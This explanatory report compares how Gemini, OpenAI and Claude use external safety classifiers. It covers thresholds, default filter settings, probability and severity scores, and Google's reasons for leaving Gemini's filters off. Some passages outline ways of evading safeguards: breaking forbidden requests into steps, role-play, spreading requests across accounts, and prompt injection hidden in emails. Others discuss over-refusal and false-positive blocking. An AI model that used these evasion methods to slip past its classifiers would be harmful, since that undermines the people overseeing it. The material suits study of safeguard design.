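# Why LLM providers differ on external safety classifiers: Gemini, OpenAI and Claude compared

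## What is an external safety classifier, and what does "optional" mean?

An external safety classifier is a system that scores the text going into or coming out of a large language model (LLM) for harm. It is separate from the LLM itself, which is the program that writes the answers in a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Providers are the companies that run LLMs and sell access to them, such as Google (Gemini), OpenAI (GPT) and Anthropic (Claude). All three train their models to decline harmful requests and also put classifiers around them, but they differ in which classifiers are optional. As of late 2026, Google leaves several of Gemini's filters off until a developer turns them on. OpenAI offers a free moderation tool and separately imposes its own checks. On its strongest public models, Anthropic runs classifiers that ordinary customers cannot switch off.

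The developer is whoever builds an application on a provider's model, and the end user is the person who uses that application. The developer controls most of these settings, and the end user usually doesn't see them.

*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three common forms of classifier. The simplest is a general-purpose LLM prompted to judge whether a text is harmful. Another is a model trained for this one job. The third, a probe, needs the least compute to run. It is a small detector that works on the main model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text. A probe counts as external because it plays no part in writing the answer, even though it uses the main model's internal data. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic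 system that combines these designs. A probe screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a second stage that uses more compute.

### The path of one request

Suppose a student asks a homework application how much energy it takes to ignite a firework. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* uses this question as an example of a dual-use request, one that a student, a display organiser or a bomb-maker could send in the same words. The application forwards the question to the provider's servers through an API, an interface that lets one program call another.

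A classifier may score the student's question before the model writes anything. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that on Claude Fable models these checks also cover files, web search results and stored memory, so an uploaded document can trigger a block. If the score is too high, the request stops. The Gemini API then returns an error, according to Google's *Safety settings*, and so does Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. Claude returns a normal response with the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category such as "bio" or "cyber", according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. The developer chooses what the student sees, and Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* recommends a friendly message over a crash or a blank page. With OpenAI's models, the student may have to wait while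 some biology and cybersecurity requests go through extra checks, after which the answer continues or the product may withhold it, according to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*.

System instructions are standing text from the developer that the model receives along with the question. They might tell it to help with school chemistry but avoid recipes for explosives. They change what the model writes but do not block anything by themselves. *Enhance Gemini model security with content filters and system instructions* (Ahmed and Iyer, 2025) points out that a developer can use them to name topics that no filter category covers and to spell out exceptions. But they are easier to get around and can make the model too cautious on borderline subjects. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company can also add its own instructions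 to steer the reply if a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, in which case the user would see only a more guarded answer.

The model then writes its reply, which may be a trained refusal. Trained refusals come from the model's own learned tendency to decline or limit a harmful answer, without a separate classifier, and to the student they look like any other reply. Providers instil this tendency by training the model on sample refusals and rewarding the responses they prefer. OpenAI used to train its models to either comply fully or refuse, depending on how harmful the prompt looked. Since GPT-5, it has penalised answers that break its policies and rewarded safe answers for being useful. On a detailed version of the fireworks question, the older o3 model gave the electrical figures in full, while GPT-5 withheld them, pointed to safety standards and offered to draft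 a list of questions for the manufacturer.

Microsoft's training exercise *Apply content filters to prevent the output of harmful content* illustrates both mechanisms. A request for help with the getaway from a bank robbery may produce an error from the filter. A request for an offensive joke about Scotsmen may pass the filter but still get a reluctant response from the model. The two are harder to tell apart on Claude because Anthropic gives both the same "refusal" stop reason, so developers have to check the category field to distinguish them.

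An output check scores the answer, either when it is complete or while it is still arriving. If Gemini's filter blocks an answer, it clears the text and gives the model no feedback, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*. Claude's classifiers can stop an answer partway through, and Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text. Some blocked requests are sent to a less capable model instead of being refused, which is called fallback. Anthropic's own applications show a notice of the switch and label the answer with the model that wrote it, but developers on the API have to set up fallback themselves. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* warns that if Azure's filter is down or too slow, the request completes unfiltered, and only an error field in the response shows that this happened.

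Some checking happens after the conversation is over. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets errors and a warning email, and it loses access to the model if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days. Developers can attach a stable code for each end user, which lets OpenAI block one person without blocking the whole application. Anthropic summarises conversations and checks the summaries for misuse that no single message would reveal. It can then warn the account holder or close the account. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million banned accounts, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals in the second half of 2024.

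This kind of review depends on records, but some business customers have a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, under which the provider does not store their inputs and outputs. OpenAI describes its temporary suspensions for suspicious cybersecurity traffic as applying specifically to organisations without a ZDR agreement.

### From a score to a decision

A classifier turns text into a number. OpenAI's moderation tool returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, and a higher score means more confidence that the text belongs in the category. This is a probability score, whereas a severity score measures how bad the harm would be. Google's example compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first might be more likely to count as unsafe, but a reader could well consider the second more severe. In a sample response from Google Cloud, a blocked answer scores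 0.95 for the probability that it is dangerous and 0.43 for severity, and the service labels these scores "high" and "medium".

The classifier blocks or flags any text that scores at or above a set threshold. Suppose it scores ten messages. Seven are harmless and score 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75. The one scoring 0.75 might be a crime novelist's question about poison. Three are harmful and score 0.45, 0.80 and 0.95.

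With the threshold at 0.70, the filter blocks two of the harmful messages and the novelist's question, which is a false positive (a harmless item wrongly blocked). It lets through the harmful message at 0.45, which is a false negative (a harmful item wrongly allowed). Lowering the threshold to 0.40 catches all three harmful messages but blocks two harmless ones. Raising it to 0.90 lets through every harmless message but also two harmful ones. No threshold gets all ten right, because two of the harmless messages, at 0.55 and 0.75, score higher than the harmful one at 0.45. Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, and reducing both requires a classifier that separates the two groups better. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the extreme example of a spam filter with a threshold of 0.9999, which will hardly ever mislabel a legitimate email but will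 probably miss real spam.

Real traffic contains far more harmless messages than this example. A filter that wrongly blocks one harmless message in a thousand will block a thousand in every million, and may turn away many more harmless users than attackers.

### Three questions inside one word

"Optional" can refer to who runs a classifier, what happens if the developer does nothing, or who may turn it off. Microsoft's filters, for example, run by default and block hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm at medium severity and above. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, any customer may change the threshold, but turning the filters off requires Microsoft's approval, so for most customers only the strictness is optional.

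OpenAI's moderation tool is optional in a stronger sense. The developer has to request the scores, and the model generates its answer as usual even when they are high. The tool therefore filters nothing unless the developer acts on the scores.

| Type | Who runs it | If the developer does nothing | Who may turn it off | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Provider | On | No ordinary developer | Claude Fable 5.2's safety classifiers |
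| On by default, adjustable | Cloud platform | On, at medium severity | Approved customers; anyone may change the level | Azure OpenAI's content filters |
| Off by default | Provider | Off | Any developer, who may also turn it on | Gemini API's adjustable filters |
| Separate tool | Provider computes the scores; developer calls the tool and acts on them | Nothing runs | Not applicable, since the developer can just not call it | OpenAI's moderation endpoint |

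A fixed filter is a provider's classifier that ordinary developers cannot switch off. An adjustable filter is one whose blocking level they can set, in some cases to off. A company may offer products of more than one type. Google has both fixed and adjustable filters, and OpenAI's account-level checks apply whether or not a developer calls the moderation tool.

A setting that appears to turn off a safety classifier may not do so. For example, users of Anthropic's applications can turn off automatic switching to another model. Anthropic says the classifiers still run, and that a blocked request then pauses the conversation until the user edits the request or manually picks a less capable model.

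### Three kinds of harm

The type of filter depends partly on what it is meant to stop. Filtering is least optional for illegal material, mainly child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Google blocks CSAM whatever the developer's settings. Anthropic compares hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, of uploaded images with databases of known material. This method recognises copies without having to assess context. OpenAI forbids developers to send known or suspected CSAM to its general moderation tool and keeps a separate image classifier for approved organisations.

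Ordinary offensive content is different because whether it is acceptable depends largely on the setting. Insults, sexual material and violent scenes may be wrong for a children's tutor but normal in a novel. Google gives the example of video game dialogue, where a developer may reasonably allow more content rated as dangerous. The developer knows the audience and the provider mostly does not, which is a reason to let the developer set the filter level. Adjustable filters mostly cover this kind of content.

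Among requests for help with weapons or serious cyberattacks, the worst cases involve chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, where one good answer to the wrong person could contribute to a catastrophe. Knowing the audience helps little, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question and the attacker can claim to be the researcher, so providers look at what the model can do. Members of the Frontier Model Forum test new models against capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. A new model may therefore need a special biology classifier even if its weaker predecessor did not.

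Strong safeguards also hinder legitimate specialists. Providers usually address this with trusted access programmes, which give vetted users fewer restrictions. OpenAI has one for the life sciences, and Anthropic runs a verification programme for defensive cybersecurity work on its Opus models.

These kinds overlap. For example, Gemini's adjustable "dangerous content" category includes instructions for weapons, and Google also lists dangerous weapons among the harms its permanent protections cover.

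### The case for a separate classifier, and the case against

The argument for adding a classifier is that trained refusals can be bypassed. The Frontier Model Forum observes that safety training changes how a model tends to respond without removing its knowledge, so rewording a request may still bring that knowledge out. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a system's safeguards, for example by breaking a forbidden request into steps or placing it in an unusual context. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on most of the target questions in a subject. This kind is the greatest worry because whoever finds one does not have to start again with each new question.

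A classifier gives the attacker a second obstacle. A story that draws the main model into role-play still has to produce text that the classifier scores as harmless, and Ahmed and Iyer stress that Gemini's filters work independently of the model. The added protection depends on how different the two systems are, since a classifier built from the same model may miss the same attacks. A provider can also change a threshold or retrain a small probe much faster than it can retrain the main model.

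A classifier also adds errors, cost and delay. It wrongly flags some harmless requests, in addition to those the model already declines by itself. Scoring each message takes computing power, and while a smaller classifier is cheaper to run, the Frontier Model Forum notes that it may also be less accurate. Delay matters most when an answer appears word by word. OpenAI's moderation scores arrive only once the whole answer is complete, so a developer who wants to screen it before showing it has to keep the reader waiting. Attackers can also evade the classifier by spreading a request over several innocent-looking steps or several accounts.

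Much of the disagreement stems from how many harmful answers get past the model's training. If the model already declines nearly everything the classifier would catch, the classifier adds little except mistakes and running costs. But a provider may accept many wrongly blocked questions to prevent a single answer that could help someone build a weapon.

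## Which Gemini filters can a developer adjust, and how do they decide what to block?

Google sells developers access to Gemini through the Gemini API and through its cloud platform, formerly Vertex AI and now part of Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Developers can also try the Gemini API in a browser through Google AI Studio. Firebase, Google's toolkit for building mobile and web apps, can connect to either the API or the cloud platform. On both, the adjustable filters run on Google's servers and work in much the same way. The developer chooses a blocking level for a category of harm, and a classifier scores the text for that category. The cloud platform also computes a second score. Google's documentation is inconsistent about which text the filters check and which settings apply by default.

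### What the categories cover

Four categories are available on both routes. Harassment covers threats, bullying and abuse aimed at a person. Hate speech covers attacks on people because of attributes such as race, religion or disability. Sexually explicit content ranges from lewd remarks to pornography. Dangerous content is the broadest category. Google's Firebase guide includes harmful acts, illegal goods, weapons and self-harm in it, so they all share a threshold. A charity that advises drug users can't relax the filter for questions about drugs without also relaxing it for questions about weapons. Google notes in *Safety (Responsible AI)* that the filters allow no finer control than a threshold for each category, and recommends pairing them with system instructions.

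The Gemini API has a fifth category, jailbreak, which Google defines as prompts designed to bypass safety filters. Unlike the other categories, it concerns how someone asks rather than the subject of the text. For example, telling the model to play a character with no rules might trigger it, whatever question follows. Google Cloud's main page on the filters omits jailbreak. *Class HarmCategory (1.153.1)*, part of Google's reference for the cloud platform's software library, lists it, but a listing there is weak evidence that the service acts on the category.

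Google seems to be retiring a sixth category, civic integrity, which targets content that could mislead voters or undermine elections. The library reference marks it as deprecated and no longer supported. But Google's *Generating content*, the reference for the Gemini API, still lists it as supported, and the Firebase guide describes it as available only for some models and regions. A developer building an election service would be unwise to rely on it.

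### Blocking levels and the default

The classifier gives each text one of four ratings in each category: negligible, low, medium or high. The developer chooses the lowest rating that the filter should block.

| Setting | Name in AI Studio | What the filter blocks | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE | Block most | Low, medium and high | Negligible |
| BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE | Block some | Medium and high | Negligible and low |
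| BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH | Block few | High | Negligible, low and medium |
| BLOCK_NONE | None | Nothing, but the application receives the ratings | Everything |
| OFF | Off | Nothing, and the application receives no ratings | Everything |

The setting with "low" in its name is the strictest, because it blocks a text even when the classifier's rating is only low.

Developers set each category separately. A war game might use BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH for dangerous content, since its characters constantly talk about weapons, and BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE for hate speech. Any category the developer doesn't set keeps its default, which according to Google is Off for Gemini 2.5 and later models, so turning on the hate speech filter leaves the harassment filter off. Developers send the settings with each request, so one application can apply stricter levels to children than to adults.

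Google Cloud also lists OFF as the default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, but the instructions for sending a test request, further down the same page, label BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE as the default. Those instructions look out of date, because their list of accepted values omits OFF even though the sample command just below sets the sexually explicit category to OFF. A developer who trusted that label would think a medium filter was running when no adjustable filter was.

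Google doesn't update the adjustable filters for a model it has already released, though it may change them for the next one. A developer who has tested a threshold can therefore expect it to behave the same way until they switch models, and should test again when they do. But Google gives up the quick updates that a separate classifier usually allows.

### Probability and severity

The Gemini API blocks on probability alone, so it can block one sentence and allow a more violent one. Google gives the examples "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up." It doesn't give their ratings, but suppose the classifier rates the first as medium and the second as low. BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE would then block only the first. BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE would block both and BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH would block neither, so no setting would block only the more violent sentence.

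Severity can also be misleading. Google gives friendly insults and mild comic banter as examples of text with high probability and low severity. Medical or historical discussions that mention violence may have low probability and high severity. A filter that used only severity might allow the banter but block a history lesson about a massacre.

The cloud platform computes both scores, each between 0 and 1, and converts each into one of the four ratings. Google Cloud doesn't give the cut-offs between ratings, but its sample outputs show some scores alongside their ratings. A severity score of 0.190 is rated negligible, 0.285 low and 0.308 medium. For probability, 0.229 is negligible, 0.716 is medium and 0.954 is high. These examples come from different categories and possibly different models, so they can't establish the exact cut-offs. They do show that the severity ratings aren't equal quarters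 of the scale, since 0.308 would then be low, and that a "medium" severity score can be well below 0.5.

### Two ways to combine the scores

On the cloud platform, the developer can choose between two blocking methods. PROBABILITY compares only the probability rating with the threshold. SEVERITY uses both the probability and severity ratings and blocks the text if either one reaches the threshold.

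We can write this as a formula by numbering the ratings from 0 (negligible) to 3 (high). Let *p* be the probability rating, *s* the severity rating and *t* the lowest rating the developer wants to block.

- PROBABILITY blocks when *p* ≥ *t*.
- SEVERITY blocks when max(*p*, *s*) ≥ *t*.

At the same threshold, then, SEVERITY blocks everything that PROBABILITY blocks and sometimes more. It can block the slashing robot example, but it won't let the friendly insults through, because a high probability is enough to block them under either method.

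In Google Cloud's sample of a blocked response, dangerous content has a probability of 0.954 (high) and a severity of 0.434 (medium). Hate speech has a probability of 0.110 (negligible) and a severity of 0.285 (low). Applying the two rules to these ratings gives the following results.

| Category | Method | BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH | BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE | BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous content | PROBABILITY | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
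| Dangerous content | SEVERITY | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Hate speech | PROBABILITY | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Hate speech | SEVERITY | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |

The dangerous content score triggers a block at every active threshold, even BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH, because its probability is high, though its severity is only medium. The hate speech score triggers a block only when the developer combines the strictest threshold with the SEVERITY method, because its severity is low but its probability is negligible. Harassment and sexually explicit content rate negligible on both scores in this sample, so no setting would block the response because of them. The filter withholds the whole answer if any one category reaches its threshold.

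In a second example from the same page, the system instruction tells Gemini to be as mean as possible, and the user asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. With every category set to BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE, the sample output shows a block for harassment, with a probability of 0.716 and a severity of 0.308, both rated medium. BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH would have allowed the answer under either method. The sample doesn't include the blocked text, but insults aimed at the universe don't harass anyone, so this looks like a false positive.

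The page repeats the same request in another programming language, where the harassment probability is about 0.0003 and the filter blocks nothing. The two code samples specify different Gemini models, and even a single model can write a different list each time. Because the filter scores the answer as well as the request, a developer who tests a prompt once learns little about how often the filter will block it.

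Google's documentation is inconsistent about which method applies by default. The Google Cloud page gives SEVERITY, and an earlier version adds that models older than Gemini 1.5 use PROBABILITY. But Google's *Generate content with the Gemini API*, a cloud reference that covers Gemini 4, states that the threshold applies to the probability score unless the developer specifies otherwise. Google's *SafetySetting* reference, last updated in October 2025, also gives probability as the default. The conflict isn't simply between old and new pages, so it is safest to set the method explicitly.

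Not every tool lets developers choose the method. The cloud platform's web console uses only probability scores, so a developer who chooses a threshold there and then uses SEVERITY in the finished application may see more blocks than expected. The Gemini API does not offer the choice either, and React Native Firebase, a software library for mobile apps, produces an error if a developer tries to set the method when using that API.

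### Off, or scoring without blocking

OFF and BLOCK_NONE both let everything past the adjustable filter. With BLOCK_NONE, the classifier still runs and the application receives its ratings, whereas OFF returns no ratings. The names don't make this difference clear. *Difference between BLOCK_NONE and OFF in Gemini API SafetySettings?*, a post on Google's developer forum, asks whether the two settings differ in practice or whether Google keeps both only for compatibility.

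Developers who want to write their own rules can use ratings without blocking. For example, a developer on the cloud platform could block an answer only if its probability is high and its severity is at least medium. This rule would stop the dangerous answer in Google's sample and allow the friendly insults, which neither of Google's methods can do at any one threshold. Before turning on blocking, a developer could also record the ratings for a few weeks to see how many ordinary conversations a given threshold would interrupt. Neither use is possible with OFF, because the application gets no ratings.

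Google recommends BLOCK_NONE to developers who have their own moderation system, but Google Cloud describes it as a restricted setting that isn't available to all users of its generally released models. OFF is the default and blocks no more than BLOCK_NONE does, so the restriction only prevents some developers from seeing the scores, without keeping any harmful text from users. The Gemini API's guide to the safety settings lists OFF and the three blocking levels but not BLOCK_NONE, so developers who follow it may not have the option.

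### What the application receives after a block

When content is blocked, the Gemini API's newer interface, the Interactions API, returns HTTP error 400, a standard web code for a request that the server won't process, and a short code for the reason. According to Google, the code "safety" means that a filter blocked either the input or the answer. The codes "jailbreak", "prohibited_content" and "blocklist" refer only to the input, and their messages begin with "Input blocked:". If the application displays the answer as it arrives, the error comes as a separate event in the stream, and the user may already have seen the opening words.

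The sample error contains only the code and a general message about harmful content, without a category or score. To find the cause, a developer can try the same prompt in AI Studio and hover over "Content blocked" to see the category and its probability.

The older method, generateContent, provides more detail. If a filter blocks the prompt, the application receives a reason and no answer. If a filter blocks the answer, the application receives a response with the text removed and a "finish reason" of SAFETY. The response also includes a rating for each category and marks the one that caused the block. Because a blocked answer arrives as a normal response, not an error, an application that doesn't check for blocks may show the user an empty message. In some programming languages, Firebase's libraries reduce that risk by turning the block into an error that the developer's code can catch.

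Developers can also use the finish reason to see whether changing a threshold could help. SAFETY comes from an adjustable filter. PROHIBITED_CONTENT and SPII (sensitive personally identifiable information) come from fixed filters, so no setting will unblock the answer. RECITATION comes from a filter that checks for text copied from existing sources.

### Do the filters check prompts as well as answers?

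Google's guide to the Gemini API's safety settings describes blocks on both inputs and answers, and according to the API reference, the settings apply to both. In a chat, the input includes the earlier messages as well as the latest one. If the filter scores all of it, an earlier offensive message could keep causing blocks as long as the application keeps sending it.

For the cloud platform, Google mostly describes the adjustable filters as checking only answers. It states that they are "only available for response filtering, not prompt filtering" and has also called them "post-response defenses". Its cloud reference likewise applies the settings to the model's responses. The simplest explanation is that the two routes work differently, but the Firebase guide covers both and describes checks on prompts and answers without distinguishing between the routes. Until Google clears this up, developers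 on the cloud platform have good reason to assume that the adjustable filters don't check prompts.

For many applications this makes little difference, since a filter on answers can still stop harmful text from reaching the user. But it misses abuse that gets a harmless reply, such as a racist message that Gemini answers politely. The developer also has to pay for Gemini's answer before the filter can block anything. A jailbreak category would be of little use here because it applies to prompts, which may be why Google Cloud's main page doesn't list one. Google Cloud developers who want to screen prompts can pay for a separate Google service called Model Armor or send each prompt to a cheaper Gemini model with instructions to judge it.

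### Image models

Imagen, Google's separate family of image generators, has a stricter default of block_medium_and_above, according to the company's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings*. Developers can choose a stricter or looser level, but the page lists no way to turn the filter off, so even the loosest level blocks the images with the highest scores. One threshold covers every kind of harm, whereas the text filters have one per category. A separate setting controls whether Imagen may generate people of any age, only adults, or no people.

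If the developer asks for them, Imagen can also return scores for twelve attributes, including "Firearms & Weapons", "Politics" and "Religion & Belief". These are narrower than the four text categories and can help a developer work out why an image scored badly.

Requests to Gemini's image models can be refused in two ways. According to Google, the model itself may decline, usually with a message that it can't generate unsafe images. The finish reason is then STOP, the same as for a successful request, so the application can't detect the refusal from that field. A filter may also block the prompt or the generated image. Numeric codes show which was blocked and why. For example, 61493863 means violence in the prompt, and 56562880 means violence in the image. Some codes cover problems that the text categories don't, such as photorealistic pictures of celebrities.

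The medium default is well documented only for Imagen, and it is probably a poor guide to Google's image models in late 2026. The page that documents it still uses the name Vertex AI, and Google has stopped updating the Vertex AI documentation. The image models in the current Firebase guide are Gemini models, such as Nano Banana 2.1, and they accept the same safety settings as the text models. Google's general rule for Gemini 2.5 and later would set their default to Off, though its page on image safety for Gemini doesn't specify a default.

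## Why are Gemini's adjustable filters off by default?

Google's reasons are that developers should choose the configuration that suits their application, and that the model is safe enough by itself for most purposes. The first is a good reason to make filters adjustable, but not to have them either on or off by default. The second supports having them off, but Google has published little evidence that tests this claim, and it recommends this default in its cloud documentation only where developers expect no malicious input.

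### From medium blocking to Off

Before Gemini, Google offered developers its language models through the PaLM API, where the adjustable filters were on by default. They covered six categories: derogatory, toxic, sexual, violent, medical and dangerous. According to Google's guide to the API, the default was BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE, the strictest setting, for derogatory and toxic text, and BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE for the other four categories. The medical category covered anything "related to medical topics", so the default could block an accurate answer about a disease.

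Early Gemini models also blocked at medium by default. Google changed this on 24 September 2024 with two updated models, Gemini-1.5-Pro-002 and Gemini-1.5-Flash-002. It announced that it would still offer the filters but would not apply them to these models unless a developer asked (Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick, 2024, *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits*).

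An earlier version of Google's Gemini API guide lists the default settings for models between those two and Gemini 2.5. The default was BLOCK_NONE for newer stable models and BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE for all others. A developer using the stable Gemini 2.0 Flash therefore got no blocking by default, while one using an experimental model got the medium filter. For the civic integrity category, the default was BLOCK_NONE for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite. For other models it was the strictest setting, but only in AI Studio.

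| Models | Default for most categories |
|---|---|
| PaLM API | Medium and above; low and above for derogatory and toxic text |
| Gemini before the 1.5-002 models | Medium and above |
| Stable models from 1.5-002 until Gemini 2.5 | BLOCK_NONE |
| Experimental and preview models in that period | Medium and above |
| Gemini 2.5 and later | OFF |

The last step, from BLOCK_NONE to OFF, changed only whether applications received the ratings by default. The September 2024 change was the one that affected end users.

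Google kept its advice to leave the settings alone almost word for word after it reversed the default. In the PaLM guide, it described medium blocking as suitable for most uses and advised developers to adjust it only if their application consistently required it, which discouraged them from loosening the filters. Google gives the same advice in the current guide, but because the adjustable filters are now off by default, it discourages developers from turning them on.

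### Google's two reasons

Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick explained that the filters would be off by default so that developers could "determine the configuration best suited for their use case". But developers can choose a level whatever the default is, and the PaLM API already let them set any category to BLOCK_NONE.

The default matters for developers who never change it. If the filters are on by default, a developer who has never read the guide will probably discover them when they block a harmless answer. That developer would have no reason to look for filters that are off until a user complained about a harmful answer. Leaving the filters off is better for these developers only if unwanted blocks would do more damage than the harmful answers the filters would have stopped.

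Google's second reason, given in its current guide to the API's safety settings, is "the model's inherent safety", which implies that the model already declines most of what the filters would catch. Google hinted at the same argument in its 2024 announcement, where it described the new models as better at following instructions "while balancing safety" and promised fewer refusals without any change to its content policies.

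### How safe is the model without the filters?

Google DeepMind, the Google lab that develops Gemini, publishes some evidence on this. Its technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models, the first with OFF as their default, describes them as "substantially better at providing safe responses" without obstructing important uses or lecturing people. For later models, the lab publishes model cards, short documents that compare each new model with an earlier one on internal tests.

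Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports a clear improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro on text and some smaller regressions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports almost no further change. In the table below, negative numbers appear to be improvements in every column.

| Comparison | Text safety | Safety in other languages | Safety of answers about images | Unjustified refusals |
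|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro against 2.5 Pro | −10.4% | +0.2% | +3.1% | +3.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro against 3 Pro | +0.10% | +0.11% | −0.33% | −0.08% |

The cards are unclear about whether a higher score is better. They mark improvements in green and describe the refusal test as measuring the model's "ability to respond to borderline prompts", which suggests that higher is better. But they also label the positive figures for safety and refusals "non-egregious", which only makes sense if those results got worse. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* resolves this for text safety by printing "Lower is better" beside its result. So Gemini 3 Pro probably gave fewer unsafe text answers than its predecessor but refused slightly more reasonable requests.

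Newer Gemini models have not improved steadily on content safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* reports better content safety than Gemini 3.5 Flash, with unjustified refusals still low. Gemini 3.7 Flash did 1.17 percentage points worse than 3.6 Flash on text safety, though Google DeepMind describes the two as performing similarly.

The cards give changes without the underlying rates, so a reader can't tell how often any of these models produces a harmful answer. But the 10.4% improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro allows a rough estimate of that model's minimum rate. Google DeepMind calls these figures absolute changes, which suggests percentage points. If the test measures the share of answers that break policy, Gemini 2.5 Pro's share would have to be at least 10.4% for a drop that large to be possible. Its adjustable filters were already off by default.

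That calculation doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary conversations, because safety tests tend to use prompts chosen to provoke bad answers, and automated graders make mistakes. Google DeepMind's staff checked the flagged results by hand and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. Even so, the calculation shows that developers learn little from a claim of "inherent safety" without a number.

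A better test of Google's argument would be to run the same realistic traffic with the adjustable filters on and off, and count how many harmful and harmless answers the filters block. None of these model cards reports such a comparison.

Google's own documents also list weaknesses in the model. The Gemini 3 Pro card lists jailbreaks as a main risk and says that this has improved since Gemini 2.5 Pro but is "still an open research problem". It also says that safety may decline over a long conversation. Google Cloud acknowledges that Gemini models can produce harmful responses, "especially when they're explicitly prompted". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists the model's training, safeguards that operate while the model is answering, monitoring and account enforcement. Google evidently doesn't rely on training alone, even though it leaves the adjustable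 filters off by default.

### Why developers want the filters off

Some applications have to handle text that a general filter is likely to block, and the PaLM guide gave several examples. A screenwriting tool might need looser settings for violent, sexual, medical and dangerous content, which are four of the six categories. A study aid for medical exams would need a looser medical filter, and an app for anti-harassment training has to show people what harassment looks like.

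Legal and translation applications have the same problem. A lawyer summarising witness statements in an assault case needs the violent details, and a translation that softens a threat is inaccurate. These applications are useful only if they faithfully reproduce other people's offensive words, but a classifier that scores the finished text may not be able to tell whether it is quoting abuse or attacking someone.

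Content moderation is the clearest case. Suppose a social network asks Gemini to judge whether a post is abusive and to explain its decision. A good explanation may quote the abuse. If the harassment filter blocks the explanation, the network gets no answer about the posts it most needs to assess. Google therefore advises developers to turn Gemini's filters off when they use it for content moderation.

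Developers on the whole seem to have wanted the change. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes a widely read blog about LLMs, called the new default "a welcome change" in *Updated production-ready Gemini models* on the day of the announcement. Discussion titles on Google's developer forum include "How can I turn off all safety filters?" and "Is the Gemini API basically useless for PG-13 romance stories?" These threads show that some developers were frustrated but not how many, because satisfied developers rarely start them.

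Complaints continued after the default changed. In the forum post *Gemini 2.5 Pro and FlashThink limitations*, a fiction writer called RandomGuy objected that Gemini 2.5 Pro still blocked strong language after they had turned the settings off. They made an exception for dangerous content, and thought Google should train the model to deflect it, turn it into fiction or refuse. This is close to Google's stated position that the model handles dangerous requests and the developer decides about the rest.

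Competition for developers may also have played a part. Google hasn't given this as a reason, but its presentation of the change suggests it. The 2024 announcement listed the new filter default alongside a price cut of more than 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, higher usage limits and faster responses. Willison's post compared the new prices with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer testing several providers would probably count a wrongly blocked answer against Gemini, so turning the filters off by default would make it more attractive. Google may also save some computing by not scoring every answer, but it hasn't said so.

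### When Google recommends the default

Google Cloud's safety overview is more cautious than Google's guide to the Gemini API. The guide claims that the model's default behaviour "covers most use cases". The overview recommends the default settings for "workflows where no malicious input is expected". It warns that they may not meet an organisation's needs and that "motivated attackers may still succeed" with jailbreaks and prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email.

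Few public applications meet that condition. An internal company tool that summarises the firm's own sales reports probably does, but a chatbot on the company's website doesn't, because anyone can type into it. Even an internal tool may not meet the condition if it reads email from outside, since a stranger could put hostile instructions in a message that an honest employee then asks Gemini to summarise.

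For user-facing applications, the overview recommends the adjustable filters as "a base level of safety". Elsewhere in its documentation, Google advises developers to leave the filters off unless they consistently need them. The two recommendations can be partly reconciled. Most requests to most applications are harmless, and the model handles those well without a filter. But a developer of a public chatbot also has to plan for the minority of users who try to misuse it, and Google's cloud advice suits that purpose better.

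Google also claims in the overview that the adjustable filters are robust against jailbreaks because they are independent of the model, but it concedes in the same entry that they miss some harmful content. An attacker who gets the model to disguise its answer may get past both the model's training and the filter.

### The other layers and what they cost

Google responds to these worries that the default is only the first layer. Developers who expect problems can add more layers, which the overview compares.

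| Tool | What it adds | Drawbacks Google lists |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable filters | Block answers in set categories of harm | No fine control; some false positives and false negatives; no check on prompts |
| System instructions | Set the application's own rules on topics and tone | The model may not follow them; attackers may get round them |
| Gemini as a filter | Judges prompts and answers against the developer's own policy | Extra cost and delay; very rare false negatives |
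| Model Armor | Screens prompts and answers for attacks, harmful content, private data and malware | Extra cost and delay |
| Data loss prevention (DLP) | Removes or masks private data and blocks chosen words | Delay; may block too much |

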